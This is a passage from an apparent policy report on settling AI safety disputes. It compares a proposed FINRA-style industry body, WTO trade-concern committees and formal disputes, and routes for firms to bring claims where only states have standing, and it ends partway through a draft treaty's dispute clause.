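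Competition among verifiers is both the main attraction and the main weakness of this design. It could produce better tests, and a developer that thought one verifier was biased could go to another. But a developer could also choose the most lenient verifier, so the scheme relies on the attorney general to notice when standards slip. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, points out that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This would make it hard for a state official to tell an outdated verifier from a lenient one.

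An opt-in scheme also reaches only developers that want the protection. A developer may skip certification to save money if it doubts anyone could prove its model caused an injury, or if it has too few assets to be worth suing. FINRA's system covers reckless brokerages as well as cautious ones.

### The case for a FINRA for AI

The government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 is a good argument for a standing body. An export-control order froze the company's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure for getting them released, according to Axios. To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Claims Journal reports that both companies objected that the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems it had found. No neutral body was available to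 decide whether they were right. Under a system like FINRA's, the companies could have read the standard in advance, received written findings and appealed.

A separate body could also give some protection from political pressure. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. The SEC would not be fully protected, since a president chooses its chair, but a private body in between would make it harder for the White House to settle a case informally.

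Hassabis's plan attracted support from people who seldom agree. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, thought it better than direct federal regulation. Kahn suggests that the plan appealed to the administration because it would start as voluntary and developers would pay for it. Such broad support is also a reason for caution, because nobody had yet specified what penalties the new body would impose.

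Amodei has long wanted something stronger than Hassabis's plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block a release from its first day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he writes, in a passage that Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes. His company is helping to plan the Standards Authority, but he presumably sees it as a first step at most.

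### Funding and independence

A body funded by an industry may be reluctant to punish it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by having more public members than industry members on its board. The Council's experts warn that this may not be enough, because public members can also acquire conflicts of interest.

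FINRA's record gives the critics some evidence. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, as saying that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year, although a consultancy that works on investors' lawsuits found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

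The consultancy has an interest in finding misconduct, and a new power may take time to use. FINRA has also tried to close down a member, Alpine. But Alpine was a small firm, and an AI body would find it harder to expel one of the few developers that fund it.

The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that only neutral funders outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. This is a better safeguard than adding independent board members, because the people writing the standard would not be paid by companies that have to meet it. The plan still needs a neutral funder with enough money. A fixed levy that developers could not withhold would be a reasonable substitute, though imposing one would probably require a law.

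In the Roosevelt Institute article *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but not all of it. He worries that policymakers could lock in a system that benefits a few large companies and their investors at the public's expense. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point about Amodei, whose company was leading the race he wanted to slow. FINRA's supporters can fairly reply that it was never meant to work alone, since the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. This defence works well for the Treasury-backed plan but not for the Standards Authority in its reported form.

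Sacks has raised the concern about large companies from the opposite political direction. He called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture" because big developers could absorb the fixed costs and makers of small custom models could not. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would address much of that problem. It would help a company like Cohere less if its next model crossed the threshold while its income remained far below Google's. Fees could rise with revenue, as they do at NAD.

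### Access and measurement

Evaluators usually get access to AI models only with the developer's consent, under a confidentiality agreement, and one release at a time. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that an oversight body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what it is allowed to see. A developer that expected a bad result could provide a model late or refuse some tests. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but told Kahn's readers that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one.

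Such a roadmap should lead to a power to demand documents like FINRA's. Until then, developers could promise access by contract and let an arbitrator treat a refusal as evidence against them. That would be much better than the present arrangement, although a developer could still withdraw before its most dangerous model was ready.

Guaranteed access would create a security risk, because a body that held unreleased models from every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and its findings might be useful to an attacker. FINRA has never had to handle such information. The evaluators could run sensitive tests inside government laboratories, as Hassabis suggests, but a developer that failed a test would need to see enough of the evidence to challenge it. A lawyer or engineer with a security clearance could examine the evidence on the developer's behalf.

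The Council's experts also point out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. This matters more for a disputes system than for a research programme. An appeal panel could easily check whether the evaluators had followed their published method. But if the parties disagreed about whether the method detected dangerous models, the panel would probably defer to the evaluators.

### Legitimacy abroad

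Foreign governments may not accept an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of international standards. The Council on Foreign Relations expects reluctance in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo. Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate its own safety duties for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

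Market access could still give the American body influence abroad. Kahn compares the body to the Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions regulators in many other countries rely on when they approve medicines. If a model had to pass the body's tests before Americans could use it, foreign developers would have a strong reason to comply, and their own governments might accept the results to avoid repeating the work. But Kahn notes that this requirement would not stop a country from building a dangerous model purely for its own military.

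Influence of this kind would not give foreign developers a fair hearing. If Mistral believed that the body had designed a test around its American rivals' models, its final appeals would be to an American agency and then an American court. The French government could complain on Mistral's behalf, but the published proposals would not oblige the body to answer.

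## Committee talks and formal rulings at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers the requirements that governments set for products, such as safety tests and labels. A member government that objects to another's requirement has a right to discuss it with that government. If it thinks the other government has broken the agreement, it can raise the matter in a committee, which can discuss it but not rule on it, or start a formal dispute, which can end in trade penalties. The WTO is a rare case in which a peer forum and a tribunal deal with the same complaints under the same rules.

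WTO members usually complain that another member's regulation is too strict. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. AI developers would more often complain that a rival was doing too little, so a forum that copied the WTO's rules as well as its procedures could weaken safety standards.

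### How the committee works

A complaint normally passes through these steps:

1. A government drafts a rule. If the rule could significantly affect trade, and either departs from international standards or has none to follow, the government must notify the other members while it can still make changes.
2. Other governments comment. The first government must discuss the comments if asked and take them into account.
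3. A government that is still dissatisfied raises a "specific trade concern" at one of the committee's regular meetings, of which there are usually three a year. Other members can support it.
4. Officials from the two sides may also meet privately.
5. The concern returns to the agenda for as long as a government keeps raising it.

Only governments can raise concerns, and they raise some of them many times. Before a March 2024 meeting, the United States had already raised concerns nine times about Mexico's proposed rules for testing cheese (WTO, 2024).

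Very few concerns become formal disputes. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, gives these totals for the years from 1995 to late 2025:

| Stage | Total |
|---|---|
| Notifications of rules | More than 61,000 |
| Specific trade concerns | 886 |
| Formal disputes involving the agreement | 57 |
| Disputes that led to a ruling on the agreement | 11 |

If each of the 57 disputes had begun as a separate concern, about 6% of concerns would have become disputes. The true share is uncertain because several governments can file disputes about the same rule, and a government can file a dispute without raising a concern first. All 11 disputes that led to a ruling also came up as concerns, in one case only after the dispute had begun.

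WTO members sent a record 5,206 notifications and raised 40 new trade concerns in 2025, according to Business and Maritime West Africa's *WTO TBT Members Mark Two Years of Verification Guidelines, Discuss Trade Concerns* (2026). At their March 2026 meeting, they discussed 70 concerns, 18 of them new.

### Why "not litigated" does not mean "resolved"

The WTO's database lists only 12 of the 886 concerns as resolved and 13 as partly resolved. The true number is probably much higher, because members of this committee rarely report how a concern ended. The sister committee on food safety and animal and plant health has better records, which list 271 concerns as resolved, 76 as partly resolved and 272 without a status. In 2025, the WTO's council for trade in goods asked its members what had become of their concerns, and they reported that close to half were at least partly resolved.

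Lachmann describes two concerns that governments stopped raising for opposite reasons. China abandoned a planned technology rule for its insurance industry, which gave the complaining governments what they wanted. In November 2022, the United States stopped raising its objections to an EU proposal on radio equipment, but it complained in its last statement that its comments "were not taken into account". The WTO lists neither concern as resolved, and someone who counted only formal disputes would treat the two cases as equal successes.

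Governments keep raising other concerns for years. Between 2017 and November 2025 they raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times, and between 2011 and 2023 they raised a related set of Chinese rules 37 times. At a meeting in June 2018, both sides did little more than refer to their statements from the previous meeting. Repeating a concern takes a government almost no effort. It also shows companies at home that the government is trying, and keeps the other side from claiming that everyone has accepted the rule.

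Members discussed 201 concerns in the committee during one recent review period. The WTO classed only 11 of them as "persistent", meaning that members had discussed them at least 16 times.

The committee also has some clear results. In March 2026 the United States welcomed Spain's withdrawal of a draft decree on consumer product labels and India's cancellation of quality rules for certain chemicals. It also reported resolving a concern with Malaysia over alcoholic drinks. But the United States was negotiating over tariffs with many of its trading partners around that time, so the committee may not be solely responsible for these results.

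### The formal route

A formal dispute starts with a request for consultations. If the two governments have not settled within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually of three people, to rule on the case. Until December 2019, either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. A ruling becomes binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

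The losing government gets a reasonable time to change its rule. If it does not, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports by an amount that matches the harm.

The official timetable allows about a year for a case without an appeal and 15 months with one, not counting the time to comply. Contested cases usually take much longer. Malaysia began a dispute over EU limits on biofuel made from palm oil in January 2021, and the panel's ruling became binding in April 2024.

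A formal dispute can change a rule that a government refuses to give up in talks. In December 2008 Canada and Mexico challenged an American requirement that labels on beef and pork state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. They won, and won again after the United States amended the rule. In December 2015 WTO arbitrators set the permitted retaliation at about $1 billion a year. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork less than two weeks later.

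That dispute took seven years, and Canadian and Mexican farmers got nothing for the sales they lost during it, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. A procedure this slow could still work against an AI testing rule that stayed in force for many years.

### The appeals paralysis and interim arbitration

The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body since 2017, according to *The Multi-party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*. The United States argued that the judges had repeatedly exceeded their powers. By December 2019, too few judges were left to hear a new appeal, and the last judge's term ended a year later. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain unable to function for years.

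A government that loses before a panel can now block the ruling by appealing "into the void." Nobody can hear the appeal, and the ruling does not become binding while the appeal is pending. Panel rulings can still become binding when neither side appeals, as happened in the palm oil case.

In 2020 a group of members that included the EU and China agreed to use arbitration instead and set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The MPIA relies on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets members settle disputes by arbitration if they agree to, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Multiparty Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*. When a case between two participants goes to appeal, three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear it, aim to finish within 90 days, and issue a binding award. The participants choose the pool by consensus and renew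 part of it. In June 2025 they appointed four new arbitrators, according to *MPIA Update* (2025).

The arrangement had 29 participants in June 2025, counting the EU and its member states as one. Counted the same way, it had 34 by March 2026, according to the list of signatories to the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). They include China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, India or South Korea. The arrangement therefore covers several governments that regulate AI, but not the United States, where most leading developers are based.

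It had produced only two awards by the end of 2025:

- In December 2022, in a case that the EU had brought, arbitrators ruled mostly against Colombia's duties on frozen fries from three European countries. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, describes how the process worked in this first appeal.
- In July 2025 arbitrators partly reversed a panel and ruled for the EU against a Chinese court practice. Chinese courts had ordered owners of patents on telecommunications standards not to pursue lawsuits in other countries. Aceris Law treats the arrangement as a novel way around the missing appeals.

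Neither case was about a product safety rule. The arrangement has more effect than the small number of awards suggests, because a government has less reason to appeal just to cause delay when it knows the appeal will lead to a binding award.

### Whether talks work because a ruling might follow

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Busch and Reinhardt, 2000), the best-known research on this question, covers formal disputes at the WTO and under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). About three fifths of the disputes ended before a panel ruled, most of them before anyone had asked for a panel. Accused governments were more likely to make full concessions at this early stage. Busch and Reinhardt conclude that the prospect of a ruling has much of its effect before a panel issues one.

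Under GATT, a losing government could block the ruling against it, yet early settlements were common even then. If the prospect of a ruling led to those settlements, governments must have feared an adverse ruling even when nobody could enforce it. That would be encouraging for proposals to create a neutral panel that could publish findings about AI developers but not punish them.

However, Busch and Reinhardt studied cases in which a government had already filed a dispute. An official who answers a question in the committee may not be thinking about a tribunal, so we can't infer from those cases how much the committee's effectiveness depends on the threat of a ruling.

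They later found two limits to early settlement. Rich countries gained more from it than poor ones, probably because they had the lawyers to make a threat of litigation believable. A small AI company in a dispute with Google might be at the same disadvantage. Governments were also less likely to settle early when other countries joined the case as third parties. Concessions may be harder to make when others are watching, which is a good reason for an AI forum to let two companies talk privately before it discusses their dispute.

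A dispute between Australia and China shows how a coming ruling can encourage a deal. In 2020 China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley, and Australia started a WTO case. In April 2023, shortly before the panel was due to publish its ruling, Australia suspended the case in return for a quick Chinese review of the duties. China removed them that August. Both countries belonged to the MPIA, an interim appeal arrangement, so neither could have avoided a binding result by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. But relations had also improved since Australia changed its government in 2022, and China might have removed the duties anyway.

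*The Role of WTO Committees through the Lens of Specific Trade Concerns* (Cássehgari Possada, Ganne and Piermartini, 2022) examined 555 trade concerns raised in committee from 1995 to 2018. It found that concerns about draft rules were less likely to become disputes than concerns about rules already in force. It recommends that governments routinely raise concerns at the draft stage and discuss a matter in the relevant committee before filing a dispute.

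Early discussion probably helps, since an official can amend a draft more easily than a law. But a government may also have less reason to sue over a draft, which might never take effect. The goods council's record fits either explanation. Lachmann reports that 52 of its 220 concerns, nearly a quarter, escalated into disputes. That is a much higher share than in the technical barriers committee, where most concerns are about drafts.

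### What happened when appeals stopped

Members used the committee more after December 2019, which suggests that they didn't take it seriously only because a tribunal stood behind it. The totals in Lachmann and in Cássehgari Possada and colleagues imply about 20 new concerns a year from 1995 to mid-2012, about 32 a year from then until the end of 2018, and about 48 a year from 2019 to late 2025. The food safety committee has also become busier, reviewing a record 76 concerns in March 2026, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members review record SPS trade concerns; group weighs transparency challenges, solutions* (2026).

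The growth in concerns may not be fully explained by governments taking to the committee complaints they would once have litigated, because the number was already rising quickly before appeals stopped. The earlier rise, from 20 to 32 a year, was proportionally a little larger than the later rise from 32 to 48. Formal disputes did fall sharply, however, from about 40 new cases in 2018 to around ten or fewer a year between 2020 and 2024.

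Governments also have far more rules to complain about, and they now raise fewer concerns per notification. By mid-2012 members had sent about 15,000 notifications and raised about 350 concerns, or 2.3 per 100 notifications. Since then they have raised about 1.2 per 100, and in 2025 they raised 0.8.

The quality of the discussion is harder to measure. Lachmann finds that governments increasingly repeat themselves when discussing concerns about digital products, and argues that these concerns have become more political. The end of appeals may have contributed, since a government that can block a ruling has less to fear from ignoring a complaint. But the repetitive exchange over China's cybersecurity rules took place in June 2018, when the Appellate Body was still hearing cases. Rivalry between China and the United States could explain the trend just as well.

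Comparing the committee's work before and after 2019 can't show whether the loss of appeals changed it, because all members lost the Appellate Body at the same time, during trade wars and shortly before a pandemic added to the disruption. A better study would compare concerns between pairs of MPIA participants, which can still take their disputes to a binding appeal, with concerns between pairs that cannot. If the threat of a ruling matters, the first group should have resolved a larger share of its concerns since 2020. This test would be imperfect because governments chose whether to join. It would also require the committee to record outcomes properly, which AI developers could easily do in a new forum of their own.

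### Concerns about AI rules

The committee has discussed AI regulation in some detail. By Lachmann's count, governments had raised 47 concerns there about the digital features of products by mid-2025, 25 of them in 2020 or later. All but one involved China, the EU or the United States. In June 2023, for instance, China questioned the EU's proposed cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements (WTO, *New Specific Trade Concerns*, 2023).

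The most important example for AI is the EU's AI Act. The EU notified its draft in November 2021, and China raised an eight-point concern in March 2022. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) summarises the main exchanges. The table compares three of them with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

| China's objection | The EU's answer | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of an "AI system" was too broad | It was neutral between technologies and followed work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | New wording, still broad |
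| Regulators should not have access to source code | They needed it to check high-risk systems and would have to give reasons | Access remains, but only if other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
| The penalties might be disproportionate | They followed existing laws, such as the EU's data protection rules | The highest fine rose from 6% to 7% of worldwide turnover, while the fine for most other breaches fell from 4% to 3% |

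China got part of what it wanted on source code, though nothing in the public record shows that its complaint was the reason. European companies and governments were negotiating over the same text and had much more influence. Lachmann concludes that the EU used the discussion to explain its law to others rather than to take their advice. China stopped asking for a narrower definition, but it may only have accepted that it would not get one.

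Azevedo calls the committee's discussions superficial because members raised important questions without exploring them deeply or proposing technical solutions. She is more hopeful about a procedure that the food safety committee adopted in 2014. It lets two governments consult through a facilitator, who works to deadlines and writes a final report. This could help with a technical disagreement, such as one over when a regulator needs source code. It would probably help less with a dispute over the AI Act as a whole, since the EU sees the Act as a flagship policy and was unlikely to rewrite it for China.

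The committee could discuss the AI Act without deciding whether it had authority over the law, but a tribunal would have to settle that question before ruling. The agreement covers goods, and much AI software reaches its users over the internet as a service. Even for goods, the agreement applies only to certain kinds of measures, including mandatory rules about a product's characteristics. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* argues that the Act meets this test. The panel in the palm oil case took a similarly broad view when it treated the conditions a fuel must meet to count as renewable as product characteristics. Other governments have resisted complaints by disputing the agreement's scope. China, for example, once told the committee that Chinese rules on moving data across borders fell outside the agreement.

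Private standards could also affect how a WTO tribunal judges an AI law. If a government's rule serves an aim such as health or safety and follows a relevant international standard, the tribunal presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The body that writes the standard must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, so the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would not qualify if it admitted only leading developers. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations, is open in principle, although Azevedo notes that few members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia take part.

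No digital concern had become a formal dispute by late 2025. The appeals paralysis cannot fully explain this for the AI Act, because China and the EU both belong to the MPIA and either could have obtained a binding award. Lachmann suggests that governments may hesitate to have a rule declared illegal if they might want a similar one themselves. China regulates AI extensively, and a ruling that limited Europe's access to source code could later limit China's access too. AI developers may likewise avoid seeking a ruling that would also limit them.

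## How firms can bring claims where only states have standing

Only governments can bring disputes at the WTO, and only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). If an AI safety treaty sent disputes to a similar tribunal, a developer that thought a foreign government or rival had broken the treaty would need another way to bring its claim. Companies in other industries can ask their own government to act for them, sue a foreign government under an investment treaty, use a tribunal whose founding treaty admits companies, or bring a claim under a contract.

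### What state-only tribunals leave out

Article 34 of the International Court of Justice's Statute gives public international organisations, such as United Nations agencies, the right to send the court relevant information, but it gives companies no such right. Article 50 lets the court ask any person or organisation for an expert opinion. If France and the United States litigated over an AI safety complaint from the French developer Mistral, the judges could consult an evaluator such as METR, but Mistral would have no right to be heard.

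States must also accept the court's jurisdiction. They can agree to send it a particular dispute, join a treaty that refers disputes to it, or make a general declaration under Article 36. Neither the United States nor China has such a declaration in force, so an AI treaty between them would need its own clause giving the court jurisdiction.

The law firm WilmerHale explains that a company has no claim of its own at the WTO. It can only petition the government that denied it a right or lobby its own government for help. Some WTO rules affect private bodies indirectly. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, for example, requires governments to take reasonable measures to make private standards bodies follow certain principles. Suppose the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning wrote a standard that unfairly excluded Mistral's products. If the agreement covered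 those products, the EU could bring a complaint against the United States for doing too little about it, but not against the Standards Authority itself.

The four routes differ in who must agree to them, whom a firm can pursue and who makes the loser comply.

| Route | Who must consent | Who may be sued | Who enforces the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espousal | The firm's government, which chooses whether to act, and the defendant state | A state | Governments, for example through tariffs |
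| Investor-state arbitration | The defendant state, usually in advance by treaty, and the investor | A state | National courts |
| Treaty-based access | The states that join the treaty, and often the firm by contract | Whoever the treaty lists | National courts, if the treaty says so |
| Contract | Every party to the contract | A party to the contract | National courts |

### Asking a government to take up the claim

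Once a government espouses a company's claim, the company loses control of it. In 1948, a Spanish court declared a Canadian electricity company bankrupt. Canada protested for some years and then stopped, so Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ rejected the case because only Canada could bring the claim. The court wrote that nationals whose government does too little for them "have no remedy in international law".

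A company's nationality normally depends on where it is incorporated. Hugging Face has French founders but is an American company, so France could not ordinarily have brought a claim on its behalf over the July break-in. The United States could not have done so either, because OpenAI is also American and the dispute involved no foreign state.

Espousal can be slow. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned a factory owned by an Italian subsidiary of the American company Raytheon. The United States took up the complaint in 1974, brought it to the ICJ in 1987 and lost in 1989.

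#### The American and European petition procedures

Some governments have formal procedures that let companies ask for help. Under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, any interested person can ask the US Trade Representative, who runs American trade negotiations, to investigate an unfair foreign practice. The Trade Representative has 45 days to decide whether to investigate, and can later impose tariffs or other restrictions.

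The EU's Trade Barriers Regulation lets a European company complain to the European Commission about a foreign barrier that breaks international trade rules. The Commission normally decides within 45 days whether to accept the complaint and finishes its examination within five to seven months. It acts only if it thinks action is in the EU's interest. A disappointed company can go to the EU's courts, but they leave the Commission a lot of discretion, and French mustard makers lost such a case in 2004.

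The EU also has a Chief Trade Enforcement Officer, who manages a "single entry point" for complaints. Complainants then receive information about how officials are assessing their complaint (Alexovičová 2024, *Enforcement of Multilateral Trade Regulation by Non-State Actors*). This is a modest right, but many WTO members have no formal procedure.

Kodak's complaint about its Japanese competitor Fuji shows how espousal works between rivals. In 1995 Kodak filed a Section 301 petition alleging that Fuji, with the Japanese government's help, was keeping Kodak's film out of Japanese shops. The United States took the matter to the WTO the next year, but it could only challenge what the Japanese government had done. In 1998 a panel ruled that the United States had not shown that Japan's measures had unfairly harmed imported film, but it did not decide whether Fuji had behaved properly.

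An AI developer would face the same difficulty. If Anthropic believed that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a model without the tests a treaty required, the American government would have to argue that China had failed to supervise DeepSeek. China could reply that its supervision met the treaty's requirements even if DeepSeek had made a mistake.

#### Which claims governments choose

Governments choose which cases to bring partly based on what companies give them. *Litigation for Sale* (Brutger, 2024) proposes a model in which firms tell officials how strong and valuable a possible WTO case is, and also provide a "bureaucratic subsidy" that makes the case easier for the government to pursue. *Plaintiffs by proxy* (Ryu and Stone, 2018) matches Fortune Global 500 companies to WTO disputes in which they had a stake. It finds that these companies lobby and make political contributions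 to persuade the US Trade Representative to file a dispute, and become more politically active once it begins.

Google or Microsoft could easily pay for this work, but a small developer might struggle, and one in a very poor country would be even worse off. Bown and Hoekman (2005) found that the poorest WTO members were almost completely absent from formal litigation over their trade rights.

Johns and Pelc (2017), in *Free-Riding on Enforcement in the WTO*, observe that governments leave many apparent violations unchallenged, including some with a significant economic impact. When a policy affects several countries, each has a reason to wait for another to pay for the case. An unfair AI testing rule could easily go unchallenged for this reason, since it would affect developers from many countries.

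A government may also bargain away what it has won. In March 2024, five American unions filed a Section 301 petition about China's support for its shipbuilders. The United States introduced port fees on Chinese ships in October 2025, then in November suspended them for a year as part of a wider trade truce. The truce may have been good for the country, but the unions could not veto it.

### Suing a foreign government under an investment treaty

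Investor-state arbitration lets a company bring its own claim against a foreign government. Suppose Microsoft built a data centre in a country that later banned the models running there. If an investment treaty protected Microsoft, it could claim compensation, perhaps by arguing that the ban was unfair or discriminated against foreigners.

The government normally consents in the treaty by making a standing offer to arbitrate with investors from the other country, and an investor accepts by filing a claim. Many cases use the ICSID Convention of 1965, which set up an arbitration centre at the World Bank. Under Article 54, courts in every member country must enforce a monetary award as if it were a final judgment of their own. They still apply their usual rules on state immunity, so an investor generally can't seize an embassy or a warship.

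Article 27 of the ICSID Convention also bars the investor's government from taking up the claim itself once both sides have consented to arbitration, unless the losing state refuses to comply with the award. A company therefore doesn't depend on its government to start the case, but can still ask for its help if the state doesn't comply.

This route has serious gaps for AI developers:

- A developer can sue a government but not a rival. If OpenAI suspected Alibaba of skipping safety tests, it would have no claim against Alibaba.
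- It needs an investment in the country. A data centre would probably qualify, but online subscriptions sold from California might not.
- It needs a treaty. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, have no investment treaty with each other.

Alexovičová notes that these tribunals typically award money rather than order a government to withdraw its rule. This suits AI safety fairly well, because a country could keep a ban it believed necessary and pay for the damage. But a large enough award, or the fear of one, could still make a government reconsider.

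### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

States can also agree in a treaty to let companies bring claims, as they did for deep-sea mining in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. The convention created the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining beyond national waters, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which has 11 judges and is part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

A private company must have a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority before it can explore or mine. Article 187 lets it bring disputes to the chamber about its contract, or about conduct by the other party that directly affects its legitimate interests. The article also lets a company with a sponsor but no contract yet challenge the Authority's refusal to give it one. A company can also claim for damage caused by the Authority's wrongful acts.

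Under Article 188, either party to a mining contract can send a dispute about the contract's interpretation to binding commercial arbitration, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The arbitrators can't interpret the convention, so if their decision depends on what the relevant part of it means, they must ask the chamber and follow its answer. This keeps the interpretation of the public rules consistent.

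On paper, the chamber's decisions are also easy to enforce, because courts in each member state must treat them like judgments of that state's own highest court.

An AI treaty could copy much of this. A developer with a sponsoring government could sign a contract with an international licensing body before training a very powerful model. If the body refused to license the model, the developer could go to a standing chamber. If the developer and the body disagreed about a deadline in the contract, an arbitrator could decide. But Article 187 does not clearly let one mining company sue another when each has a separate contract with the Authority, so an AI treaty would need an extra clause for disputes between rival developers.

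The system is also largely untested. By the end of 2025, the chamber had issued one advisory opinion, in 2011, and decided no contested cases. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the American government for permission to mine in international waters. A developer that disliked an AI licensing body might similarly move its work to a country outside the treaty, and the risk would be much greater if that country were the United States.

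### Using a contract

Companies can bring claims against one another under a contract without a treaty on AI or a government's permission. The clothing brands in Bangladesh accepted arbitration this way. If Anthropic and Alibaba agreed by contract to run certain tests before releasing a model, either could take the other to arbitration. The winner would still depend on national courts to enforce the award, but could ask courts abroad to do so under the New York Convention.

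The system for resolving domain name disputes usually works without a court order. Since 1999, anyone registering a ".com" domain name has had to accept a dispute policy in the contract. A trademark owner who thinks someone has registered its name in bad faith can file a complaint, and a panel decides, usually within a few months. If the owner wins, the company that manages the registration cancels or transfers the domain name unless the registrant promptly goes to court.

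Cloud providers could do something similar for AI. Amazon, for instance, could rent large amounts of computing power only to developers that agreed to let arbitrators decide whether they had kept their safety promises, and suspend service to any that ignored a ruling. This would reach many developers that might never volunteer for arbitration. It would also give a few cloud providers a great deal of power, and could raise antitrust problems if they jointly decided to require arbitration. Developers with their own data centres could avoid the requirement.

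A contract can't settle every dispute that a treaty might cover. For example, a contract between Anthropic and Alibaba couldn't make China change a testing law, and it wouldn't bind a company that refused to sign.

### How private access changes the cases

*Legalized Dispute Resolution* (Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter, 2000) presents the best-known theory of what happens when private parties can bring international claims. It compares tribunals by how independent the judges are from governments, who can bring a case, and whether rulings take effect through national courts. Governments largely control all three in "interstate" systems but have much less control in "transnational" ones.

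The theory predicts more cases when individuals and companies can bring claims themselves. Governments worry about their wider relations with one another, while a company may care mainly about its losses. Each case also lets judges clarify the law, and a successful claim encourages others to try. The European Court of Human Rights fits this prediction well. States have brought only a few dozen cases against one another there since the 1950s, while individuals have filed hundreds of thousands of applications.

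Private access also allows claims that states are unlikely to bring, such as those against the claimant's own government. In the early 1960s the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos challenged a Dutch import duty on a chemical from West Germany, a claim its government would probably not have taken up. A Dutch tribunal referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 1963 that private parties could rely on European treaty rights in national courts. An AI developer with similar access might argue that its own regulator was breaching a safety treaty by favouring a national champion.

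There are good objections to this theory. Governments may give private parties access where they already trust one another and want closer ties, as in Western Europe, and that trust could then explain some of the tribunal's success. Private access also does not guarantee cases, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber shows, and a tribunal can be busy without it. Governments filed about 600 disputes at the WTO in its first 25 years. Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter accept that the WTO is something of an exception and point to the companies that push governments to act.

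Posner and Yoo (2005) argue in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* that, outside Europe, tribunals tend to work better when governments control them more tightly, partly because governments can abandon a tribunal whose rulings they dislike. Helfer and Slaughter replied the same year that this argument relied on poor measures of success.

An example from southern Africa supports the worry that governments will walk away. The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) accepted claims from private parties. In 2008 it ruled for a farming company and other landowners whose land Zimbabwe had seized, in a case that no government was likely to bring. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling. The region's leaders responded to the case by suspending the tribunal in 2010, and in 2014 they adopted a new protocol that would limit it to disputes between states.

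### What AI treaty proposals say about disputes

Under the most detailed recent proposal, only governments could file formal complaints. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of its Executive Council.

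The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Those between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Under Article XI, a dispute would go through these steps:

1. A government notifies another government of its concern and informs the Executive Council.
2. The second government acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
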